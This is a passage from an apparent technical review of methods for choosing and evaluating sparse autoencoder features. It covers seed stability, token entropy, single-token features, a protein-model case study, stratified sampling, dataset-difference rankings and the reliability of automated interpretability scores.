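Reconstruction contribution predicts stability well on its own but adds almost nothing to the other statistics. This is expected, because switching off a feature with activation $z$ raises the squared error by roughly $z^2$, so the statistic largely repeats activation strength. Frequency adds nothing once the other five statistics are known. Activation strength is useful both alone and in combination, so strength rankings are better supported as a guide to stability than as a guide to readability.

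Crowded features reappeared across seeds more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because training runs would have no nearby alternatives to an isolated feature but could learn different directions in a crowded region. One possible explanation they offer is that crowded regions correspond to important concepts, to which every run devotes many features.

Features in crowded regions seem to have true counterparts in other dictionaries, although they also have more chances to match something by accident. Lim and colleagues tested whether accidental matches could explain the result in two ways. First, they rotated the second dictionary at random, which preserves its crowding but destroys any real correspondence with the first. Crowding then predicted matches no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501. Second, they checked whether matched features fire on the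 same tokens. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a feature and its second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions.

The predictor works on other models as long as its inputs are scaled properly. When fitted on Pythia-70m, it had an AUROC of 0.846 on Pythia-160m and 0.819 on Pythia-410m, both close to the AUROC of a predictor fitted on the model itself. On GPT-2 small, its AUROC was 0.414, worse than guessing, because the statistics were on a different scale. The regression standardizes each statistic by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and it was using the means and standard deviations from Pythia-70m. Reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2, so it overwhelmed the other statistics. Recomputing the means and standard deviations on GPT-2, which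 requires no labels, raised the AUROC to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a predictor fitted on GPT-2 itself.

Part of the difference in scale probably comes from the first token position, which Lim and colleagues kept. In GPT-2, the activation vectors there are 34 times as long as the median. Leaving that position out might make the transfer easier, but they did not test it.

Fitting the predictor requires training autoencoders with several seeds at least once, and Lim and colleagues tested it only on the middle layers of small models with TopK autoencoders. A predictor fitted after 50 million training tokens scored only 0.697 on the same model's dictionary after a billion tokens. The predictor was also weaker, at 0.708, for a dictionary with 256 features active per token, where only 3.4% of features were stable. All their runs used the training data in the same order, which probably makes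 features look more stable than they would if the order varied too.

A researcher with a single dictionary and no fitted predictor can still use crowding and activation strength to decide which features to read first. The risk is that crowding favors features that fire on a single word.

### Measuring token variety

A simple measure of token variety is the share of a feature's firings that fall on its most common token. Token entropy uses the whole distribution. If $\pi_i(v)$ is the share of feature $i$'s firings that fall on token $v$, then

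$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v)\,\ln \pi_i(v).$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally often on each of 50 tokens has an entropy of 3.9. $e^{H_i}$ converts entropy into an effective number of tokens. For example, if 90% of a feature's firings fall on "the" and the rest are spread evenly over 100 other tokens, the entropy is 0.79 and the effective number is 2.2.

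Two corrections make token entropies easier to compare across features. The first is to merge variants of the same word before counting. Tokenizers treat "bank", "Bank" and the same words with a leading space as four different tokens, so a feature for this one word could otherwise have an entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The second is to draw the same number of firings for every feature, such as 100. This removes most of the bias that makes rare features seem less varied than they are, which arises because a feature with ten firings cannot have an entropy above $\ln 10$, or 2.3.

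A feature with low entropy can still depend on context. One that fires on "the" only in legal contracts has an entropy of zero, but a text search for "the" would miss the context it depends on. The way to check for this is to measure the share of the token's occurrences that the feature fires on. If it fires on nearly every "the", it is a word detector, but a share as low as 1% is a reason to examine the feature more closely.

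Entropy can't replace stability as a signal either, because Gerasimov and colleagues found low-entropy and high-entropy features in both their stable and unstable groups. Among the low-entropy features, the stable ones tended to correspond to whole words or close synonyms, while the unstable ones tended to correspond to punctuation and word fragments.

### Two views of single-token features

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) regard features that mostly reconstruct common tokens as uninteresting. They estimate that in public autoencoders for GPT-2 small, 35% to 45% of features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training text, where some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others. A model's activations also depend heavily on the last few tokens. An autoencoder can therefore greatly reduce its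 loss by memorizing frequent tokens, and the resulting features reflect the text more than the model's processing.

Their remedy is to give the autoencoder a lookup table with one learned vector $\ell(t)$ for each token $t$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + \ell(t).$$

The lookup table supplies what the current token alone predicts, so the features can represent the rest. In these autoencoders, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token presented without context. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each of several dictionaries on a complexity scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. The lookup table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK autoencoders and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU ones. They note that 20 features is a small sample.

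The same test can filter an existing dictionary. A researcher passes each token in the vocabulary through the model on its own, after the start marker, and records which features fire strongly. For GPT-2, this takes about 50,000 very short inputs. In one layer, a minority of features did not respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm judged these features more interesting.

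Automated interpretability scores tend to be higher for features that fire on few different tokens, because a feature that fires on one word is easy to explain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) plots these scores against token entropy for Pythia-6.9b. Even models with random weights produced single-token features that were easy to explain, but only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that the model has learned something when the feature fires on many different tokens.

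In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a much narrower definition. They take the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly and require that the second-highest activation be at most 70% of the highest, that at least 60% of the tokens be forms of one word, and that the token be a whole word. In GPT-2 small, the published explanation contained the word itself for 64% of the features that qualified and 8% of other features.

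Across all 12 layers, 364 features qualified, about 0.1% of the total, and 91% of them were in the first layer. Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate of 35% to 45% comes from the same collection of autoencoders. The estimates differ by a factor of several hundred mostly because their definitions differ, since a feature that responds to a common token can also respond to many others. The share of a dictionary that is "single-token" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.

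Cho and colleagues also found that removing single-token features significantly lowered the model's score for the corresponding token in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, autoencoder family and layer they tested. These features are therefore part of how the model works, even if there is little to discover about them.

The decoder directions of single-token features are also unusually close together. In the first layer of GPT-2, their average cosine similarity was 0.103, against 0.022 for other features. If this holds for their nearest neighbors too, a shortlist of the features with the closest neighbors will contain more single-token features than a random shortlist. Ranking features within bands of similar token entropy is better than ranking them all together. Researchers studying vocabulary can then concentrate on the lowest band, and those studying more abstract concepts on the higher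 ones.

### Comparing both signals on a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook compared stability and token variety as filters on the same features in their study of Boltz-1, a protein-structure model. Biologists have already annotated many functional sites in proteins, so the researchers could check afterwards what each filter had discarded.

In the first comparison, the most and least stable features, matched for firing frequency, were equally readable. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature was readable, so there was little variation in readability for stability to predict. A broader sample did show a correlation between stability and readability, but part of it came from features for single amino acids, which are both stable and easy to read. The next comparison used lower frequencies, where a test based on biological labels had shown the clearest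 benefit from stability. The results for stability may therefore be better than they would be in a band chosen in advance.

Researchers drew 150 features from one layer's dictionary of 2,048, taking 50 from each of three equal bands between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency. They then removed saturated features (those with an activation density above 0.85) and features that fired in fewer than 10 proteins, which left 141.

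Claude Sonnet 4.6 then took the intruder test on each feature, with 24 to 54 trials for each. Each trial showed five stretches of 33 residues, with the residues on which the feature fired highlighted. A feature passed if the model found the intruder in at least half the trials, compared with 20% for guessing. Only 17 of the 141 features passed, but 61 would have passed if they had only needed to beat chance at the 5% significance level.

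Jedryszek and Crook then asked how many of the 17 features a simple filter would have found. To measure stability, they matched features one to one across three seeds and averaged the absolute cosine similarities between each feature's decoder vector and those of its two matches. They set the cut-off at 0.5, which is looser than the 0.7 rule. The other measure, residue precision, is the share of a feature's firings that fall on its most common amino acid. It is the protein equivalent of the top-token share and requires only one dictionary. Five of the 17 features fired at known functional sites: three where proteins bind zinc, one at other binding sites, and one at a histidine in a motif characteristic of kinases, a family of enzymes.

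| Features judged | Number judged | Passed | Judged per pass | Functional-site features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 17 | 9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Residue precision of at least 0.5 | 25 | 14 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 1 |

Both filters cut the number of evaluations per successful feature by more than three-quarters, but residue precision found more of the successful features. With 17 evaluations each, residue precision would have found 12 and stability 9, a difference too small to be conclusive in a sample this size. Residue precision was clearly better at ranking the features overall, with an average precision of 0.77 against 0.40 for stability.

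Residue precision is also cheaper. Judging all 141 features cost $28.76, probably less than training two extra autoencoders, so the stability filter would probably have cost more than it saved. For the whole dictionary, the filter would cut the estimated cost of judging from $420 to $43, which might make training more seeds worthwhile.

### What the stability cut-off discarded

The stability filter removed four of the five functional-site features: all three zinc features and the histidine feature. The histidine feature fired on 9 of the 23 copies of its motif in the data. In the proteins that contain the motif, it fired on no other histidine. Selecting by residue precision excluded only the histidine feature, which fired on fewer than 20 residues, too few for a reliable estimate.

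Most of the features the filter removed respond only in particular contexts. Of the 17 features, seven respond at least weakly to many occurrences of their preferred amino acid, and the filter kept six of them. It kept only three of the ten context-specific features. Across the whole layer, training with different seeds reliably produced the same broad detector for each amino acid but often produced different narrow ones. For each of the 18 amino acids with more than one dedicated feature, the feature that covered the most occurrences of that amino acid was stable, compared with only 29 of the other 78 features.

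The descriptions of the narrower features also held up better. A language model described each feature, and Jedryszek and Crook checked the claimed context against biological annotations and predicted protein structures. The claim held for nine of the ten context-specific features but only two of the six broad ones they could test.

The lost features might still belong to a subspace that reappears under every seed, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2. Jedryszek and Crook looked for such a subspace around the three zinc features, the histidine feature and a fourth zinc feature that had narrowly failed the intruder test. The overlap between seeds averaged 0.13, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1, compared with 0.36 for ordinary amino-acid features. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five features and one way of grouping them, but it does not support the idea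 that the concepts survive in another form.

Stability is therefore better for deciding which features to read first than which to exclude. A researcher could study mostly stable features but include some unstable ones that fire on few tokens and only in particular contexts.

### What the protein judge was tracking

The judge was mostly looking at amino acids, which seriously limits what the success of residue precision shows. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that picks the intruder using only the mix of highlighted amino acids. Over 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3% of the time and the judge 34.3%. The rule also passed 16 of the 17 features that the judge passed. In 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the other four examples, the judge's accuracy fell to 15.3%, no better than guessing.

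So residue precision predicted success on a test that rewarded consistent amino acids. The instructions in the prompt probably made this worse, since the judge had to consider the amino acid's identity before anything more complex. The researchers also considered residue precision only after noticing that it tracked the judge's accuracy on these same features, so its advantage needs to be confirmed on new ones.

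The same problem can arise with language models, because a feature that fires on a single word easily passes the ordinary intruder test. A test of whether such a feature depends on context should use an intruder passage that contains the same word, highlighted in the same way, but where the feature does not fire. Few such passages exist for a pure word detector, because it fires on nearly every occurrence of the word. A feature that fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers has plenty of them, and a judge that can still find the intruder must be using the context.

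## Combining the rules into a shortlist: a worked example

The selection statistics often disagree about which features to study, and the following invented example shows by how much. A researcher has run one dictionary on 1,000,000 tokens, put all activations on one scale, and is considering six features:

| Feature | Firings | Activation strength | Count above 2 | Count above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
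| A | 8 | 9.0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 320,000 | 1.5 | 70,000 | 200 |
| C | 900 | 6.0 | 880 | 620 |
| D | 30,000 | 4.0 | 29,000 | 6,000 |
| E | 5,000 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 12,000 | 2.5 | 7,000 | 400 |

Feature A fires in only one document, and feature D fires on only one word. The others fire on many words in many documents.

### Five rankings of the same features

| Rank | Firing frequency | Activation strength | Overall mean | Count above 2 | Count above 5 |
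|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (32%) | A (9.0) | B (0.48) | B (70,000) | D (6,000) |
| 2 | D (3%) | C (6.0) | D (0.12) | D (29,000) | C (620) |
| 3 | F (1.2%) | D (4.0) | F (0.03) | F (7,000) | F (400) |
| 4 | E (0.5%) | F (2.5) | C (0.0054) | C (880) | B (200) |
| 5 | C (0.09%) | B (1.5) | E (0.0015) | A (8) | A (8) |
| 6 | A (0.0008%) | E (0.3) | A (0.00007) | E (0) | E (0) |

Feature A ranks last by frequency but first by strength, because activation strength is averaged only over the tokens where a feature fires, and A's eight firings were all strong. All eight come from one document, so the average of 9.0 is effectively a single observation. A might not fire at all in another million tokens.

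B ranks first by frequency and only fifth by strength, but it still has the highest overall mean. Across the six features, frequency varies 40,000-fold and strength only 30-fold, so the ranking by overall mean is almost the same as the ranking by frequency. The one difference is that C ranks above E, because C's firings are 20 times as strong, which outweighs E firing nearly six times as often.

B's rank changes most between the two thresholded counts. Only about 22% of its firings exceed 2, but it still has more than twice as many firings above 2 as D. Only one in 1,600 of B's firings exceeds 5, compared with one in five for D and about two in three for C. Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 therefore moves B from first to fourth and C from fourth to second. E fires on 0.5% of tokens, but its count is zero at both thresholds, so these counts alone can't distinguish it from a dead feature.

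### Filtering before ranking

The minimum of 100 firings, which guards against averages based on too little data, removes A. The maximum of 10% of tokens moves B to the separate list for dense features, whose strongest examples rarely share a visible topic. The remaining four features, ranked by strength, are C (6.0), D (4.0), F (2.5) and E (0.3).

The two filters remove most of the differences between the rankings. Before filtering, three of the rankings have B, D and F as their top three, the strength ranking has A, C and D, and the ranking by count above 5 has D, C and F. After filtering, four of the five rankings have C, D and F as their top three, in varying order, and the frequency ranking has E in place of C. In a real dictionary, thousands of features could pass both filters, and the hundred to read would then differ much more from one ranking to another.

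A floor and a ceiling fixed in advance leave the same features whichever is applied first, but picking the top features has to come after both. Taking the top three by strength before filtering would leave C and D and miss F. Taking the top three by overall mean before filtering would leave D and F and miss C, the strongest feature that passes both filters.

Percentile cut-offs also depend on which features earlier filters removed. For instance, Jedryszek and Crook sampled protein features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, but those features lay between the 0th and 52nd percentiles of a differently filtered set from the same layer. Bands with fixed limits, such as 0.01% to 0.1% of tokens, don't change with the filtering.

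The shortlist also depends on which firings the filters count. If both filters counted only activations above 2, B would pass the 10% ceiling, because it exceeds 2 on only 7% of tokens, and E would fail the floor, leaving B, C, D and F. The ceiling should count all firings, because researchers usually define dense features that way. The floor should count whichever firings the researcher plans to average or read.

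A sensible order for the whole process is therefore:

1. Exclude special tokens and duplicated text, and put activations on one scale, because these steps change every statistic.
2. Apply the floor, the ceiling and any minimum number of documents.
3. Rank the survivors or sample from them.
4. Use a language model or a person to judge the selected features, since this costs the most per feature.

### Deciding whether to keep feature D

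D is the only feature in the top three of all five rankings, and it passes both filters. It fires on only one word, which must be one of the most common in the language to account for 3% of all tokens. Whether D belongs on the shortlist depends on what the shortlist is for, so it can't be decided from the statistics alone.

In a search for abstract concepts, D is probably a distraction, and features like it can be common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports that, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the top 100 candidate "reasoning" features fired more strongly when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into ordinary text.

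D is a good choice for other purposes. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for writing fluent text that activates a chosen feature, and it deliberately includes some features that fire on only a single word so that the difficulty varies. D could also matter to someone tracing how a model predicts its next token, since Cho and colleagues found that removing single-token features usually lowers the model's score for the corresponding token.

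The earlier check for dependence on context is worth running before dropping D. If D's word occurs 60,000 times, D fires on only half of them, and the difference between the two halves may be worth studying.

### Taking the top features or sampling from every band

Taking the top $N$ features is the quickest way to find good ones if the ranking works. The alternative is to divide the surviving features into frequency bands and draw the same number at random from each. In the example, the 0.01% to 0.1% band contains C, the 0.1% to 1% band contains E, and the 1% to 10% band contains D and F. Drawing one feature from each band gives C, E and either D or F, whereas the top three by strength are C, D and F. Sampling by band ensures that someone reads E and can check the assumption behind the strength ranking, that weak features are uninformative.

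Sampling also makes it possible to estimate how many features in a dictionary are readable. Suppose that 10,000 features in a dictionary of 16,384 pass the filters, and a researcher reads 50 from each band:

| Firing frequency | Features in band | Features read | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 6,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 3,500 | 50 | 30 |
| 1% to 10% | 500 | 50 | 40 |

Overall, 90 of the 150 features are readable, or 60%, but this overstates the share among the survivors. The most common band supplies a third of the sample but only 5% of the survivors. The correct estimate weights each band's readable share $r_h$ by the band's share $W_h$ of the surviving features:

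$$\hat{r} = \sum_h W_h\, r_h = 0.60 \times 0.4 + 0.35 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.49.$$

With $n_h$ features read in band $h$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{r_h(1-r_h)}{n_h}} \approx 0.048,$$

or about 5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 150 survivors would be slightly more precise, with a standard error of about 4 points, but it would include only seven or eight features from the most common band. Equal sampling is better for comparing bands, and simple random sampling is better when only the overall share matters.

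The top 150 features by strength can't support such an estimate. Even if all 150 were readable, the true share among the 10,000 survivors could be anywhere from 1.5% to 100%, because the other 9,850 had no chance of being selected. A random sample justifies generalizing to the rest because every feature has a known chance of being in it.

The estimate of 49% also covers only the features that passed the filters, about 4,900 of which would be readable. The readable share of the whole dictionary would then be 30% if none of the 6,384 excluded features is readable and 69% if all of them are. To estimate that share, the researcher would have to treat the excluded features as additional bands and sample from those too.

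Jedryszek and Crook needed no weights because their three bands were equal in size, but their 12% pass rate applies only to the range of frequencies they sampled. Graham and colleagues divided features into three levels on each of three scales: how often they fire, how varied their vocabulary is, and whether they fire on isolated tokens or across whole passages. They chose at least two features for each of the 27 combinations, 205 in all. These features cover a wide range, but they looked for "interesting" ones within each combination instead of drawing at random, so averages over the 205 do not describe the dictionaries they came from.

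*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* notes that uniform random sampling may under-represent the features that contribute most to the model's behavior. Sampling equally from each frequency band partly corrects this if those features also fire often. The researcher can also use this sample to approximate the frequency-weighted average described earlier, by weighting each band by its number of firings.

### Using the difference between two datasets

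When a researcher has two collections of text to compare, such as replies from two chat models, another way to rank features is by the difference in how often they fire. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, count documents instead of tokens. If feature $i$ fires in a share $q_i^A$ of the documents in dataset A and $q_i^B$ of those in dataset B, its score is

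$$\Delta_i = q_i^A - q_i^B.$$

To compare one dataset with several others, Jiang and colleagues take a feature's frequency in that dataset and subtract its highest frequency in any of the others. They only need to know which dataset each document came from, so nobody has to label individual documents. The texts also don't have to come from the model the autoencoder was trained on. Jiang and colleagues used one dictionary of 65,536 features, trained on Llama 3.3 70B, to compare the outputs of many different models.

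The procedure relabeled the 200 features with the largest differences, and a language model summarized them as at most ten hypotheses. A judge then checked each hypothesis against every reply. One finding was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. The procedure used about an eighth to a half as many tokens as asking a language model to compare the replies directly.

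Counting documents can hide large changes in common features. Suppose each document has 500 tokens and firings are independent. If D's frequency falls from 3% of tokens to 1.5%, it still fires in more than 99.9% of documents, so its score is almost zero. If C's frequency falls from 0.09% to 0.045%, the share of documents in which it fires falls from 36% to 20%, a difference of 16 points. For features as common as D, comparing token frequencies is better.

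A single weak firing is also enough to count a document. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, count documents the same way and acknowledge that this ignores activation values. One of their features fires most strongly on the Space Shuttle, but it also fires more weakly on the verb "shuttled" and an aircraft carrier called Enterprise. Counting a document only if its strongest activation passes a threshold would exclude many such cases.

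With so many features, some large differences will arise by chance. If a feature fires in half of the documents in both datasets and each dataset has 1,000 documents, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. Among 60,000 independent features like this, the largest difference would typically be about 9 points even if the datasets did not differ. A simple safeguard is to choose the features on half of the documents and measure their differences on the other half.

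*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) compares each feature's whole distribution of activations in two image datasets. It ranks features by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and uses the difference in means to tell which dataset activates the feature more. Broad concepts often dominated this ranking, so the method first removes the half of the features that score lowest on a measure of how well each responds to a single concept. For example, a test might compare two sets of dog photographs, with surfboards in some pictures of one set and motorcycles in some of the other. The method worked about as well when the distinguishing object was in only 5% of the images as when it was common.

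A large difference shows that a feature distinguishes the datasets, but not why. If one model uses D's word more often than another, D could rank near the top. That ranking is useful for describing the two models' styles, but it would be misleading as evidence that they reason differently. Ranking features by the ratio of their firing frequencies gave similar results in the study of supposed reasoning features, so changing the formula does not solve this problem.

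### What to report

A reader should be able to reconstruct the shortlist from the report. For the six-feature example, the entries would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 1,000,000 tokens, with the name of the corpus, the kind of text, and how the researcher handled special tokens and duplicates |
| Unit | Tokens |
| Thresholds | Firing means an activation above zero; floor of 100 firings (0.01%); ceiling of 10%; ranking by activation strength |
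| Features removed | Floor removes one (A), leaving five; ceiling removes one (B), leaving four |
| Baseline | Random sample of the surviving features |

The corpus affects which features are available. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 258 of the features sampled from Pythia-160M fired at least once on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, but only 215 did on Wikipedia. Even a seemingly mild rule can remove many features; requiring ten activating examples per feature cut the number from another model, Apertus-8B, by 51%. If a feature fails more than one rule, the order of the rules affects how many features each step removes. Feature A, for example, would also fail a minimum of ten documents. The report should therefore give the order as well as the numbers.

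The report should also explain how the researcher chose the cut-offs, as Jedryszek and Crook did for their frequency band. If the shortlist also uses automated interpretability scores, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends reporting which model wrote the explanations, how many examples it saw, how those examples were selected, and how many times the researchers repeated the random draw. On three of the four scores tested, the top ten features from two different draws overlapped about as little as expected by chance. For rankings based on firing statistics, a similar check is to rebuild the shortlist from the second half of the corpus and report how many features remain.

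The random baseline should come from the features that passed the filters. If it came from the whole dictionary, improvements from the filters would look like improvements from the ranking. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) drew their random and ranked features from the same eligible pool and found that the ranking added only a little.

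## Testing whether selected features are meaningful and influential

Firing statistics can help researchers choose which features to study, but they can't show that a feature's examples share a meaning, that it fires on most inputs with that meaning, or that the model uses it. Each of these needs a separate test. The test for meaning comes first because a researcher who can't describe a feature can't tell which inputs it should fire on.

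### Do measures of meaning agree?

The most direct comparison for image models comes from Chiaburu and colleagues. They trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three image encoders (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP), three image collections (birds, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the object photographs of Caltech 101) and three autoencoder types (ReLU, TopK and matching pursuit). They then computed seven measures for each dictionary:

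| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | How well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations |
| Density | Share of features active on the average patch |
| Out-of-distribution score | How far decoder directions are from the nearest real activation vector |
| Coherence | Highest cosine similarity between any two decoder directions |
| Connectivity | Share of feature pairs that fire on the same image at least once |
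| Monosemanticity score | How similar the images that activate a feature are |
| Automated interpretability score | How well a language model predicts patch activations from an explanation |

Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation with an absolute value above 0.6, and all three were among density, the out-of-distribution score and coherence. Two of these correlations had the opposite sign from the one theory predicts. For example, sparser dictionaries contained pairs of more similar directions, although sparse features are supposed to go with nearly perpendicular directions. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single reference-free measure (one that uses no ground truth) is enough to verify that vision features are interpretable.

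The last two measures in the table were both designed to capture interpretability, but they can rank dictionaries in opposite orders. The dictionary with the highest interpretability score (0.433) had the second-lowest monosemanticity score (0.001), while the one with the highest monosemanticity score (0.106) had an interpretability score of only 0.162.

Part of this disagreement comes from how the monosemanticity score handles rare features. Let $\tilde z_a$ be a feature's activation on image $a$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $S_{ab}$ be the similarity of images $a$ and $b$. For $n$ images, the score is

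$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} \tilde z_a\,\tilde z_b\,S_{ab}.$$

The formula divides by the number of all image pairs, including those in which one or both images don't activate the feature. A feature that fires at full strength on 1% of images can score at most about 0.0001, even if those images are all alike. One that fires at full strength on half of all images scores 0.1 if those images have an average similarity of 0.4. The score therefore tends to be higher for features that fire often, so it would be a poor check on a shortlist that includes rare ones. Dividing by $\sum_{a \neq b} \tilde z_a \tilde z_b$ instead would remove most of this effect.

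Another problem is that a feature's firing can follow a readable pattern even when its decoder direction may mean nothing. All six ReLU dictionaries for ViT and SigLIP have a coherence of exactly 0.2111, despite different training images and two different encoders. That is close to the value for 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, so the decoder directions probably moved very little from their random starting values. This is possible because about half of the features were active on each patch, and with that many active, even random directions can reconstruct the activations well. Yet these six dictionaries had interpretability scores between 0.15 and 0.35, higher than those of most TopK dictionaries.

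The correlations also compare whole dictionaries, and the interpretability score covers only the top 200 features of each. They don't show whether the measures agree about individual features within one dictionary, which is what matters for a shortlist.

Chiaburu and colleagues checked their interpretability score against people's predictions. Participants saw five images with a feature's activations marked on them, described what the feature detected, and then predicted its activations on ten new images. Sixteen people gave usable answers for two features, one for tree branches and one for water. On the 14 images where the feature fired, the language model's accuracy correlated with the participants' accuracy at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Both features had obvious themes, so the study can't show whether the score separates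 clear features from unclear ones.

### How much scores depend on the pipeline

An interpretability score also has to be repeatable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested this on features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It rescored the same features after changing the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the explanations or the wording of the explanations. The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature's strong activations all fit its explanation.

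The test uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}.$$

An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

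| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Changing the examples makes feature scores less reliable than any other change does. A different corpus can change a score for good reasons, since a feature for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia and on code. A new random draw from the same corpus should hardly matter, but after one, the simulation and purity scores no longer showed any sign of lasting differences between features.

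The type of autoencoder mattered much less. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the autoencoder type for less than 7%. The type's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%. The instability of individual features' scores isn't visible in the averages. Pythia-160M's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora while individual features changed rank. It isn't visible in the explanations either, which remained similar even when the scores varied widely.

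Averaging several draws is the obvious remedy. If one draw has an ICC of $r$, the average of $K$ independent draws has a reliability of

$$\frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)\,r}.$$

Detection would need 14 draws on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. That many draws is practical for a shortlist of 100 features but not for a whole dictionary. Simulation and purity have ICCs near zero, so no realistic number of draws would be enough for them.

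These figures may be worse than a larger study would find. Each corpus had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, so many features had few examples to draw from. The experiment also used a single judge and one layer per model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends checking the stability of the scores before relying on them, by repeating the scoring with at least one new draw. It advises caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

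### Controls with random networks and shuffled inputs

A repeatable score can still reflect something other than what the model learned. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that even transformers with random weights yield single-token features with plausible explanations, probably because a random network still gives each token its own characteristic vector, which an autoencoder can pick out.

The matching control is to randomize the model's weights, train a second autoencoder on the randomized model's activations, and apply the same filters, ranking and scoring to both autoencoders. The fairest comparison is between features in the same band of token variety. If the trained model's features score no higher than the randomized model's within a band, their scores are not evidence that the trained model learned anything. For a published autoencoder, this control requires training only one new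 autoencoder.

Shuffling the captions tests the judge rather than the network. When Chiaburu and colleagues randomly reassigned captions among patches, the average interpretability score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the judge was using the captions' content rather than, for instance, guessing the usual spread of activations. Shuffling can't detect a judge that relies on the wrong part of the content, as the judge in the Boltz-1 protein study did when it relied on amino acids.

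A third comparison is between the autoencoder's features and the model's own activations. On DINOv2's final layer, the ReLU autoencoder's features had a higher average interpretability score than the individual entries of the activation vector (0.35 against 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 against 0.060). So whether the autoencoder made the model easier to interpret depends on the measure.

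### Does the feature cover its apparent meaning?

A feature whose examples all concern harmful requests might still fail to fire on most harmful requests. Reading its examples can't reveal this, because they include only texts on which it fired. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to its examples. In their test, a language model writes new texts similar to 15 of the feature's examples. Ten of these have the highest activations, and the researchers sample the other five, favoring stronger activations. Each example has the firing tokens marked and includes ten tokens of context on each side. The sensitivity score is the share of ten new texts on which the feature fires.

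The test leaves out written explanations because one that was too broad could lower the score. When the researchers added explanations to the prompt in early trials, the new texts activated the features less often.

They applied the test to features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and most did well. Sensitivity correlated more strongly with interpretability scores (0.24) than with frequency (−0.06). But of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the texts that resembled their examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

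The generated texts seem to have been good. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Some low scores are noise, because ten texts allow only a rough estimate. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Three of the eight highly interpretable features with a sensitivity of zero may have scored that low because the new texts began with the relevant words, without the context that normally comes before them.

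However, the 6% covers only features that were relatively easy to test. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features but excluded 79% because they were too rare or no longer fired reliably on shortened examples. The second criterion removes features that depend on long contexts, which could well be less sensitive.

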